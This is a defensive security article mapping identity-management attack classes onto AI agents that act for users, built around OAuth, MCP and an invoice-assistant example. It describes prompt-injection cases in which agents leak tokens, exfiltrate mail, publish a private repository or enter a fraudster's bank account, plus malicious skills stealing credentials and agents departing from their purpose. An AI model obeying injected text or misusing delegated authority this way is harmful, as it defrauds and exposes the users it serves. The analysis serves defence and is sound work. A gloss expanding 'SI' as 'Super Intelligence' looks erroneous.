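# Applying identity-management attack taxonomies to AI agents that act on behalf of users: impersonation, credential theft and delegation abuse

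## Identities, credentials and delegated authority, and how an AI agent uses them

Identity management is the part of computer security that controls who or what may use a system, and for what purpose. It covers the accounts an organisation opens for its staff, the passwords and keys for those accounts, and the rules about which account may access which data. Security analysts have long sorted attacks on it into classes. In credential theft, an attacker obtains someone's password or key. In impersonation, an attacker deceives a person or system into treating the attacker's actions as someone else's. Abuse of delegated authority means using permission granted by one party to another for a purpose the grantor never intended. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that nobody granted.

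Those classes were developed for human users and conventional programs. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls outside tools to complete a task, such as searching a mailbox or updating a database. It needs credentials, which are anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, key, token or certificate. It also has a principal, the person, organisation or program it acts for. Much of what protects an ordinary program's credentials also protects an agent's. The main difference is that an agent acts on the text it reads, so the text of an email can change what the agent tries to do while its credentials all stay valid.

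### Identification, authentication and authorization

Someone collecting a parcel from a post office gives her name, which is identification. She shows a passport and the clerk compares the photograph with her face, which is authentication. The clerk then checks whether she is entitled to take the parcel, which is authorization. These steps can fail separately. A man who shows a genuine passport but asks for his neighbour's parcel passes authentication and fails authorization. If he brings a signed note from the neighbour, the clerk can hand the parcel over and write both names in the book. The note is a delegation, in which a principal grants some of its authority to another party and both remain identifiable.

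The digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define these terms more exactly. Their *Glossary* defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity within a given context and never to another. Authentication is how a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device. To authorize is to decide to grant access, typically by automatically evaluating the subject's attributes. The glossary's general definition of a subject includes devices, software and services, but the guidelines themselves cover only natural persons, so the methods for programs come from other sources.

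### How people, devices and services prove who they are

A person proves her identity with something she knows, such as a password, something she has, such as a phone that receives a code, or something she is, such as a fingerprint. A passkey is stronger than a password because it is a private key that her device uses only with the genuine site, so a fake login page cannot steal it.

Devices commonly use certificates, which are digital documents in which a certificate authority binds an identifier to a public key. A device shows that a certificate is its own by signing data with the matching private key, which it never sends. In mutual TLS, named after the protocol that encrypts web traffic, two machines check each other's certificates as they connect.

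Programs that run unattended have traditionally used service accounts, which belong to a job, such as a nightly backup, rather than to a person. Many of these accounts authenticate with a static API key, a long secret string that an administrator copies into a configuration file. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such keys an antipattern for agents because they convey no identity, involve no cryptographic proof, tend to live long and are hard to replace. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has since adopted the draft. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on early agent deployments, makes the same criticism and adds that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

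Workload identity removes the need for a copied secret. A workload is a running piece of software, and the platform that runs it confirms its identity. In SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), each workload has an identifier that resembles a web address. A provisioning component first checks evidence about the workload, such as where it is running and how it is configured. If the evidence satisfies local policy, the component issues a short-lived credential tied to that identifier and renews it automatically before it expires. A thief who copies the credential therefore has little time to use it. Kasselman and colleagues treat an AI agent as a workload and require it to have exactly one such identifier.

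*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes two limits of workload identity. First, the evidence comes from whoever controls the infrastructure, so another company that cannot inspect those machines has little basis for trusting it. Second, workload identity confirms what a program is, but not how it behaves, which matters for an agent. The second limit is harder to engineer around. The same agent, with the same certificate, may do its job properly in the morning and something quite different in the afternoon because of a document it read in between.

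### An OAuth grant, step by step

A workload identity establishes which program is calling, but not whether that program may read a particular employee's mail. The old solution was to give the program the employee's password, which let it do everything she could do. She could withdraw access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that used it. OAuth, a widely deployed framework for delegated authorization, replaces the password with a token.

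Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft that consolidates the current rules, use the example of a bank customer who wants a financial management service to see her transaction history. OAuth gives each party a role. The customer is the resource owner and the financial management service is the client. The bank's data service is the resource server, and its sign-in system is the authorization server. In the usual form of the grant:

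1. The client sends the customer's browser to the authorization server with a request for a particular kind of access, for example to read transactions but not to make transfers.
2. The customer signs in there and approves the request. The client never sees her password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, a temporary credential whose only use is to obtain a token.
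4. The client authenticates itself to the authorization server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client presents the token with each request to the resource server, which validates it and, if all is well, returns the data.

Many access tokens are signed records that the resource server can check on its own. The IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires each such token to carry an issuer, a subject, an audience and an expiry time. The audience is the service that should accept the token, so a mail service should refuse a token issued for a ledger service. The expiry time limits the harm from a leak. The token's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. When an agent acts for a user, Kasselman and colleagues put the user's identifier in the subject field and the agent's in the client field. A token that names both parties in this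 way is called an on-behalf-of token.

When the access token expires, the client can get a new one without asking the user to approve access again. To do this, it presents a refresh token, which only the authorization server accepts. A program that needs access on its own behalf, without a user, can authenticate as itself and receive a token under the client credentials grant.

A plain access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens, which work only if the presenter proves it holds a particular key. They also stress that OAuth handles authorization and does not authenticate users. OpenID Connect, a separate standard built on OAuth, provides user authentication.

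Under this framework, the authorization server evaluates policy when it creates the token. The resource server then only has to validate the token, so services don't need their own copies of the rules. But unless a service adds its own check, nothing verifies before the token expires that the client is still pursuing the purpose the user approved. This rarely matters for a budgeting program whose code is fixed, but it matters a good deal for an agent, which can take on a new purpose halfway through a task.

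### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so a conventional program carries out actions such as opening a mailbox. Kasselman and colleagues describe the loop in which the two run. A user or another system gives the program a task. The program assembles the context, which is everything the model receives: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model returns either an answer or a proposed tool call with arguments, such as a search of the mailbox for last week's messages with attachments. The program makes the call, attaching whatever credential the tool requires. It then adds the result to the context and runs the model again, until the model or the program's own logic ends the task.

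The credential should stay with the program throughout. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model any access to credentials, because a model with a token in its context could use it, expose it or be prompted to disclose it. This rule is sensible, but a model that has never seen a token can still propose a harmful call, and the program will attach the token to it.

The weak point is the context, where the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the body of a stranger's email all reach the model together. Nothing guarantees that the model will treat the email only as information. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that causes it to follow instructions its principal did not give. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a message, a web page or the output of a tool. An agent in this position resembles a confused deputy, an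 older term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry which controls help to prevent prompt injection and which can reduce the damage once it has happened.

Even without an attacker, an agent receives less definite instructions than older software does. South contrasts a button click, which clearly records what the user wanted, with a scanned invoice with a spoken command, or a long email thread forwarded with a brief instruction. The agent has to infer from such material both the task and how much authority the user meant to give.

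According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems through a common interface. In MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that runs the model, and it creates a separate client for each server. A server is a program that offers tools or data.

### The invoice assistant

In one example, a company's suppliers email their invoices to an employee in accounts. Her AI assistant reads the invoices in her mailbox, enters the supplier, amount and bank details in the company's ledger, and prepares the payments. It reaches the ledger through an MCP server that the finance department runs. A person with the right to approve payments still has to release each one. In a careful installation, the credentials would be as follows.

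| Step | Credential | Whose authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee signs in and approves the assistant's access | Her passkey, which she uses only at the company's authorization server | The employee's |
| 2. The assistant's program authenticates itself to the authorization server | A short-lived workload certificate | The assistant's own |
| 3. The program sends the context to the model | A token from the client credentials grant | The assistant's own |
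| 4. The program fetches invoices from the mailbox | An access token with the mail service as audience and a scope of reading mail | The employee's, by delegation |
| 5. The program asks the MCP server to enter an invoice | An access token with that server as audience and a scope of creating entries | The employee's, by delegation |
| 6. The MCP server writes to the ledger | A service account, or a new token that it obtains in exchange for the one it received | The server's own, or the employee's |
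| 7. The program prepares a payment | An access token with the payment system as audience and a scope of creating drafts | The employee's, by delegation |
| 8. An approver releases the payment | The approver's own sign-in; the assistant has no credential for this step | The approver's |

The program also stores refresh tokens so it can process invoices that arrive after the employee has gone home. These tokens outlast the access tokens and need at least as much protection.

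Step 5 follows the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), under which the MCP server acts as an OAuth resource server. When the client requests a token, it must state which server the token is for. That server must check that it is the token's intended audience, and must not pass the token on. However, authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the same machine as its client and talks to it directly should instead take its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives from the operating system at startup. A tool can therefore use MCP without anyone checking a token.

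Step 6 is the least settled. South notes that MCP had no full standard for how a server authenticates to the systems behind it, so implementers often built their own. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a token exchange, in which the server exchanges the token it received for a new one addressed to the ledger. If the server used a shared service account instead, the ledger would record that the MCP server made an entry but not the employee's name, unless the server supplied it separately.

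AI agents mostly rely on ordinary identity management. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists the parties to a typical deployment as a user, a host, clients, servers, authorization servers and the resources behind them, and argues that the protocol's latest authorization rules apply long-established OAuth practice to this larger set of parties. But according to NIST, people commonly share their own passwords with agents, or run agents on a laptop under their own user account. If the employee did that here, one credential would give the agent access to the mailbox, the ledger and the payment system. The agent could also release payments if she had that right, and the logs would show only her name.

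The careful version prevents that, but suppliers' text still enters the model's context at step 4, and the model uses that context to propose the calls at steps 5 and 7. If an invoice contained an injected instruction that led the assistant to enter a different bank account, the ledger and the payment system would each receive a valid token, with the right audience, for an operation within the token's scope.

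## Choosing an attack taxonomy and listing who holds what authority

The invoice assistant can prepare a fraudulent payment without anyone stealing a token or exceeding a scope. To find weaknesses like this in advance, a security analyst needs a taxonomy of attacks and an inventory of who holds what authority. No published taxonomy covers everything the analyst needs. Older taxonomies cover stolen and forged credentials in detail but don't account for a program whose purpose changes. Newer ones do, but they often mix causes with consequences.

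### Taxonomies from conventional security

Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE in 1999. The name stands for six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each breaks a property that a system should have. For example, spoofing breaks authentication and elevation of privilege breaks authorization. The analyst draws a diagram of the programs, data stores and flows between them, then considers the six threats at each point. For the invoice assistant, this soon raises useful questions, such as whether someone could pose as the finance department's MCP server.

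STRIDE is harder to apply to an instruction hidden in an emailed invoice. Tampering doesn't fit, because the email arrived exactly as its sender wrote it. Elevation of privilege fits better, since a supplier has caused a ledger entry that suppliers aren't allowed to make. But the usual remedy is to check the caller's permissions, and that wouldn't stop this attack because the caller is the assistant, which is allowed to make the entry.

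ATT&CK is a catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups techniques by the intruder's aim at each stage, such as gaining access to credentials or moving from one machine to another. Its identity techniques include stealing an application's access token and logging in with a valid account. Many entries include examples from documented intrusions and advice on detection, so ATT&CK is the best older source on how attacks appear in logs. Its identity techniques mostly describe an intruder who gets into a system and acts there, but someone who attacks an assistant through a malicious invoice never logs in, and every call in the logs comes from the assistant.

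NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, group threats by stage: enrolling a person, authenticating her, and passing the result to another organisation. The tables for authentication pair threats with countermeasures, and the threats include theft, duplication, phishing, guessing and compromise of the user's device. An analyst can use these tables almost unchanged for the employee's sign-in. They don't cover the assistant, which is not a person, or what someone does after proving who she is.

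The IETF's two OAuth threat documents are the most precise for tokens. RFC 6819, from 2013, sorts threats by the part of the system under attack, such as the client, the authorization server or the resource server. RFC 9700, which updated it in 2025, starts from what attackers can do, such as run a malicious website, control the network or get hold of an access token. RFC 6819 considers malicious clients that trick users into granting access, but neither document has an entry for an assistant misled by an email, which is an honest client using tokens its user approved.

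### Lists written for AI agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the entries and match most of them to an incident:

- ASI01, goal hijack: an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do
- ASI02, tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way
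- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse: the agent acts with authority it should not have
- ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities: a tool or other outside component is malicious or compromised
- ASI05, unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning: planted falsehoods influence the agent's later work
- ASI07, insecure communication between agents: someone forges, alters or replays their messages
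- ASI08, cascading failures: one fault spreads through several connected agents
- ASI09, exploitation of human trust: a convincing agent leads a person to approve something harmful
- ASI10, rogue agents: an agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives examples that show why goal hijack and identity abuse are separate entries. In the goal hijack example, an attacker sends a company an email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the thread, it instead uses the employee's own permissions to send earlier messages and attachments outside the company. In the identity abuse example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores software. During a handover, the token leaks to another agent with fewer privileges. An attacker sends that agent a request, and it uses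 the token to make a private repository public.

An investigator would look for different things in the two cases, because every credential was where it belonged in the Copilot example, but a token had reached an agent that should never have had it in the GitHub example. The other entries are harder to separate. One incident can involve both a supply chain vulnerability, which concerns where an attack starts, and cascading failures, which concern how its effects spread. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* adds that identity abuse often follows from prompt injection. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to sort incidents.

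MITRE's ATLAS applies the layout of ATT&CK to attacks on AI systems. It includes prompt injection and techniques that target agents' tools and configuration. Like ATT&CK, it is organised around the attacker's actions, so an analyst still has to work out whose authority the agent was using at each step.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, sorts attacks by the attacker's position. An external attacker can only change material that the agent may later read. A user-level attacker can write to the agent's input directly, and an internal attacker can reach its model or memory. Among external attacks, the survey distinguishes injected instructions from false data that contains no instruction, such as a wrong value for a payment. An invoice that simply states the fraudster's account number is the second type, so a filter that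 looks for injected instructions would miss it.

The list closest to identity management is the AI-Identity Risk Taxonomy, which Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, divide into eight domains:

1. Authentication and credential integrity
2. Access governance and entitlement
3. Data exfiltration via non-human identity
4. Prompt injection and agent manipulation
5. Accountability and governance failure
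6. AI supply chain and model provenance
7. Foreign state and geopolitical risk
8. Physical infrastructure and compute governance

They count 37 sub-categories, although their table has 39 rows. They sort them mainly by organisational context and accountability, which suits a manager assigning responsibility better than an analyst tracing an attack. For instance, an AI system that poses as a human employee comes under authentication, while an agent that poses as another agent comes under prompt injection. Some rows, such as the concentration of data centres in a few regions, are not attacks.

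Kurtz and Krawiecka rate each risk as critical, high or medium by combining its likelihood with its probable impact. They draw on documented incidents, regulations, industry surveys and reports on state-backed attackers. They acknowledge that the ratings are expert judgement as of March 2026 and that nobody has tested them against large-scale incident data. The taxonomy is most useful to an analyst for building the inventory, because it includes things that people forget to list, such as orphaned identities, which stay active after their project has ended, and shadow identities, which a team created without telling anyone.

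### The incident data behind OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), and for the 2026 edition it checked expert opinion against incident records for the first time. OWASP's announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents. ReversingLabs, a software security company, gave more detail, drawing on the document itself and an interview with the project's founder, Steve Wilson. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to sort. The final ranking gave three quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one quarter to the incidents.

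Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP attributes the gap to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if injection seldom succeeded, or if companies didn't disclose it when it did. Vulnerability databases also mainly record flaws in products, so they might never include a case where one company's assistant obeyed a malicious email. The available data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

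Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking low in the vote and high in the records. The vote and the records agreed much more closely on excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

The ranking mostly reflects what practitioners worry about and is a poor guide to how often each attack happens. It also concerns a different kind of system from an agent. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP now uses the LLM list for models that serve as components of an application and the agentic list for models that act. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors compiled the agentic list from expert review and public consultation and illustrated it with individual incidents. A low rank on either list does not justify leaving a class of attack unchecked.

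### Four working classes and a test for borderline cases

The four classes from identity management remain the most practical starting point: credential theft, impersonation, abuse of delegated authority and privilege escalation. They correspond to four things an identity system is supposed to guarantee: only the rightful holder has the credential, the party that appears to be acting is the one acting, authority is used for the purpose it was granted for, and nobody has more authority than they were given. Each failure leaves different evidence and needs a different repair. For example, a company can revoke a stolen token, but if an agent misused a token it was entitled to hold, replacing the token would let the agent do the same again.

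The four classes omit denial of service and treat a data leak as the result of an attack rather than a type of attack. They have no separate class for prompt injection, because injection describes how an attacker gets in and can lead to any of the four. Published lists differ on whether injection is an identity attack in its own right. OWASP gives manipulation of the agent its own heading, as do Kurtz and Krawiecka, while *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls it a way of bypassing authorization.

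Most real attacks have several steps, and the analyst should classify each step separately. For a borderline case, these questions, taken in order, give an answer:

1. Did the attacker obtain a credential at this step? If so, it is credential theft.
2. If not, did a person or system mistake one party for another? That is impersonation.
3. If not, did the actor use a permission that nobody had granted it? That is privilege escalation.
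4. If not, did the actor use a real permission for something its grantor did not intend? That is abuse of delegated authority.

Someone who copies a token and then uses it to read a mailbox commits credential theft and then impersonation. OWASP's GitHub example is privilege escalation, because the agent that received the token used a permission that nobody had meant it to have. It involved no credential theft, since the attacker never saw the token, and no impersonation, since nobody was mistaken about who was asking. In the Copilot example, the assistant used the employee's real permissions to do something she never asked for, which is abuse of delegated authority.

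The second question is more useful if it counts impersonation only where someone makes a false claim of identity, through a name, an address, a certificate or a token. Otherwise, any injected instruction could arguably count as impersonating the user. An email that tells the assistant to change a supplier's bank details involves impersonation only if the sender also pretends to be someone else, such as the finance director. Better authentication of senders might stop that pretence.

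### The inventory: principals and two graphs

The classes tell the analyst what to look for, but applying them depends on knowing what each party was entitled to do. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers:

| Layer | Who belongs there | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human user, from whom the authority comes | The accounts employee |
| 1 | The operator, who configures the agent and sets its policies | The company |
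| 2 | The main agent, which plans the task and selects tools | The assistant |
| 3 | Sub-agents to which the main agent gives part of the work | None |
| 4 | The tool endpoints, which carry out the operations | The mail service, the MCP server, the ledger and the payment system |

For each principal, the analyst records the identifier, owner, credentials and their expiry dates. For an agent, the record should also include the tools it can call, the agents it can create and the sources that can add text to its context. Surapani and colleagues recommend this wider record because a list of credentials alone misses much of what an agent can do. An unregistered agent that borrows a shared key, for example, appears to other systems only as the key. Interviews and a search for old access grants will usually reveal more agents than the official register lists.

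The analyst then draws a delegation graph, with an arrow from each grantor of authority to its recipient, labelled with the permission and its expiry. In the invoice example, two arrows run from the employee to the assistant, one for reading mail and one for creating ledger entries. The graph should obey attenuation, the rule that each further grant may narrow authority but never widen it. The invoice graph breaks this rule if the employee may only create ledger entries but the MCP server can delete them through its service account. Grants can also branch and merge, so the analyst should add up all the permissions each agent receives. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that separately approved grants can combine into access that nobody approved.

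A content graph shows where text comes from and where it can go. Arrows run into the assistant's context from the employee's request, the suppliers' emails and the results of earlier tool calls, and out of it to each tool the assistant can call. Stored memory needs arrows both to and from the context, because text the assistant saves today may influence a tool call next month.

The suppliers hold no authority over the ledger, so the delegation graph has no arrow from the suppliers to the ledger. But the content graph has a path from every supplier, through the mailbox and the assistant's context, to the call that creates a ledger entry. The mail service appears in both graphs because the assistant needs permission to read it and because it supplies text from strangers.

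Last, the analyst compares the graphs at each tool call, noting whose authority the call uses and whose text could have prompted it. The analyst marks every call where someone without that authority can influence the arguments. In the invoice example, these are the calls that create a ledger entry and prepare a payment. A supplier's text must have some influence on both, because the assistant's job is to copy figures from invoices, so a mark does not prove there is a flaw. It shows that the call needs another check besides a valid token.

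The comparison goes out of date quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public MCP repositories. A new tool, or a changed description of an old one, can expand what an agent can do even if the agent's code stays the same. Each such change should prompt a new review of both graphs.

### Whose identity the agent should use

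The delegation graph depends on whether the agent runs as the user, as a shared service account, or under its own identity with authority that the user delegates to it. The operator makes this choice early, often without much thought.

| Arrangement | Who appears in the logs | What a misled agent can reach | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the user | The user only | Everything the user can reach | Change the user's credentials, which disrupts her own work |
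| As a shared service account | The account, without the user unless the program adds her name | Everything the account needs for all its users | Disable the account, which stops the agent for everyone |
| Under its own identity, with delegated authority | Both the agent and the user | What this user delegated to this agent | Revoke that one grant |

Letting an agent run as the user is the quickest option to set up, and developers often prefer it for agents on their own machines. In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST object that the agent then impersonates the user and has broad access, so the organisation can no longer prove who did what. If someone changed a supplier's bank details, the log would show the employee's name whether she, her agent or a thief made the change.

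A service account separates the agent from the employee. This suits a nightly backup, because the program does the same job for everyone each time. But an assistant that serves fifty employees through one account needs the combined permissions of all fifty, and it must itself decide which ones apply to the current request. If it decides wrongly, one employee can read another's mail. Shared credentials between agents are still common. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an Entro Labs finding that 45.6% of teams rely on shared API keys when one agent authenticates to another.

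An agent working for a particular person should have its own identity and an on-behalf-of token. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend this and think existing standards can support it in many companies. This is harder for consumer services, because a shop or bank has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person. An agent that works for no particular user, such as one that watches a server for faults, can reasonably use its own identity alone.

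Separate identities limit how far an attack can go and make it easier to trace, but they do not stop an assistant from misusing its permissions.

### Two views to test

Fisher and Galluzzo argue that many of the identity problems with agents, such as shared passwords and overly broad access, are decades old. They want new protocols to build on standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which already deal with much of this. But they also warn that an agent may try many routes to its goal, and that even one with strictly limited access may exploit a vulnerability or use a forgotten credential to gain more.

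The most direct objection comes from an unsigned reader comment under the post: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Another reader points out that every identity can be known and every authorization valid while the agent drifts away from what its user wanted. Some other commenters sell products in this area, so their remedies call for caution, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. The Box Commons makes a related argument in its formal submission to NIST, *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), that an agent should have to pass a behavioural certification before it may act in sensitive settings.

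Much of the disagreement is about how narrow a permission can be. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity software company, told ReversingLabs that no one can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but that permissions can define exactly what a fooled model may do. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, replied in the same article that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would put more effort into noticing failures quickly and correcting their causes.

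The invoice assistant example gives some support to both. If the company allowed payments only to bank accounts that a person had already verified, an injected account number would achieve nothing. But permission to enter invoices has to allow amounts that nobody knew beforehand, so an inflated amount from a real supplier would still pass. Narrower permissions reduce the harm a misbehaving agent can do, but permissions narrow enough to prevent all harm would often stop the agent from doing its job.

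NIST has not yet settled what guidance to give. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The center asked what problems agents bring that other software does not, and took comments until April 2 (NIST, 2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), NIST summarizes the comments, invites more on a rolling basis, and describes the project as a potential one whose scope is still open.

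An analyst can't wait for that guidance, but can test the two views on a particular installation by asking three questions about every class of attack:

- **Is the target the same?** The target is what the attacker wants to obtain or control, such as a token, a person's trust or a payment.
- **Is the way in the same?** A stolen laptop and a leaked configuration file are old ways in, while a sentence in an invoice that changes what a program does is a new one.
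- **Does the old control still work?** To answer this, the analyst follows the attack through the installation and finds the check that would stop it. A control that stops a different attack of the same class doesn't count.

For an API key left in a configuration file, the answer to all three questions is yes, and Fisher and Galluzzo's advice applies directly. For a sender-constrained token, the answers depend on what the attacker makes the agent do. If a malicious web page leads the agent to reveal the token, the attacker has used a new method to reach the same target. Sender-constraining still works in this case because the thief lacks the key needed to use the token. But if the page leads the agent to make the harmful call itself, the control has no effect, because the agent's program supplies both the token and the proof that it holds the key.

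## Checking for credential theft

An attacker who wants an employee's account usually targets the employee first. In phishing, the attacker sends her to a fake login page and collects what she types. Some fake pages pass her password and one-time code to the real site as she enters them, so the code gives little protection. Passkeys protect against this, but attackers can also use them as a pretext. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela et al., 2026) describes attackers who used this pretext to deceive people, secured lasting access through the victims' multi-factor sign-in, and then went through their files and email.

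An attacker who steals a session doesn't have to log in. After the employee signs in, the site gives her browser a cookie, a string that the browser sends with each later request so that she doesn't have to sign in again. If malware copies the cookie from her laptop, the attacker can use her session, however strong her sign-in method was.

Attackers steal a program's secret by finding where it is stored, since there is no person to deceive. An application's secret is more useful to a thief than a single token, because the application uses it to request new tokens. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published in November, describes attackers who used ARTEX, an agentic framework for testing security by attacking it, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. With a secret, they could act as the application inside the organisation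 that used it, and their AI agents then carried out further actions there. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published later that month, names six groups that abused the framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, and finds that it sped up work they were already doing.

The agents in those attacks belonged to the thieves, and the type of theft was not new. But leaked secrets now go unnoticed for less time. Microsoft found more than 40,000 exposed credentials in the identity directories of 2,500 customer organisations, and estimates that AI search tools have cut the time to exploit them from hours to seconds. The estimate calls for some caution because it comes from an announcement of a product that finds such credentials.

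### Where an agent's credentials lie

An agent's credentials can end up in more places than an ordinary program's, because the agent collects text from its tools and often saves some of it.

| Place | What it may hold | How a secret gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | API keys and database passwords for the agent's tools | A developer publishes the file along with the code, or malware reads it |
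| Environment variables | Keys that the program receives at startup | Other code that the program runs, such as an outside tool, reads them |
| Logs | Tokens that a developer printed while looking for a fault | Anyone who can read the logs can copy them |
| The model's context | Secrets in tool output, emails or pasted text | The model repeats them in an answer or puts them in a tool call |
| Stored memory | Secrets that the agent saved during an earlier task | A later task, perhaps for someone else, brings them back |
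| Suppliers | Tokens and keys for many customers | An intruder at the supplier takes them all |

Configuration files are the most familiar of these. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* explains that the credential for a data source may be stored on the MCP server or in the client's configuration. The client is in theory safer if it obtains a token when needed and keeps it in a vault, a separate store for secrets. But GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that setup guides for popular MCP servers often tell users to write the key directly into the configuration file, which exposes the key if they then publish the project.

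Environment variables keep a secret out of the file but don't stop other code on the machine from reading it. This matters for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. Many frameworks run these scripts on the user's computer with all the access the agent has. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found a skill that advertised weather forecasts while its script sent the user's credential file to an attacker.

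Credential theft through the model's context has no close equivalent in older software. When an ordinary program prints a token, the token appears on a screen or in a log. Agent frameworks also add whatever a tool prints to the model's context. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one Google Workspace skill printed its access and refresh tokens, so a request to show them in the output was enough to obtain them.

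That request can also come from a stranger. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inside GitHub's automated jobs. The tool could expose the jobs' secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub. The "s1ngularity" malware instead took over AI command-line tools that its victims had already installed and used them to search for secrets. According to Microsoft, it leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

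Secrets remain in stored memory and saved workspaces long after the task that needed them. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. One was a token that gave access to a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation. An attacker can gain even more from a supplier. GitGuardian also found a flaw at Smithery, which hosts MCP servers, that exposed a single overprivileged token. An attacker could have used it to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and access thousands of customers' keys.

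A copied bearer token works as well as the original, however the thief obtained it. The mail service checks the token's signature, audience, expiry time and scope, which are all the same in the copy. None of these checks limits which computer may send the token, so a thief can use it from a rented server in another country.

### What the counts measure

GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for text that looks like a credential. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 24,008 were unique secrets in configuration files for MCP. GitGuardian tested them where it could and confirmed that 2,117, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. This is a minimum, because many kinds of credential can't be tested automatically. Both figures are totals rather than rates, so they show that the problem is common but not how likely a particular company's file is to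 contain a key. GitGuardian also sells tools for finding secrets, which gives it a commercial incentive not to understate the problem.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 arose entirely outside code, in chat and ticketing tools such as Slack and Jira. An agent with permission to search a company's chat can read any secrets posted there.

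GitGuardian also scanned data that Shai-Hulud 2, a malware campaign, had stolen from 6,943 infected machines. It found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have left the others in place. The malware didn't search agents' memory folders, and GitGuardian thinks the true number is higher. But 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software, so the sample doesn't represent developers' laptops.

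Chen and colleagues measured something closer to an agent in use. They took a random sample of 17,022 skills, 10% of those on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. A keyword search and an analysis of the code narrowed these to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials, three times under normal conditions and three times with a malicious instruction planted in content the skill would read. Three reviewers then judged the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520, or 3.1% of the original sample, leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 on purpose.

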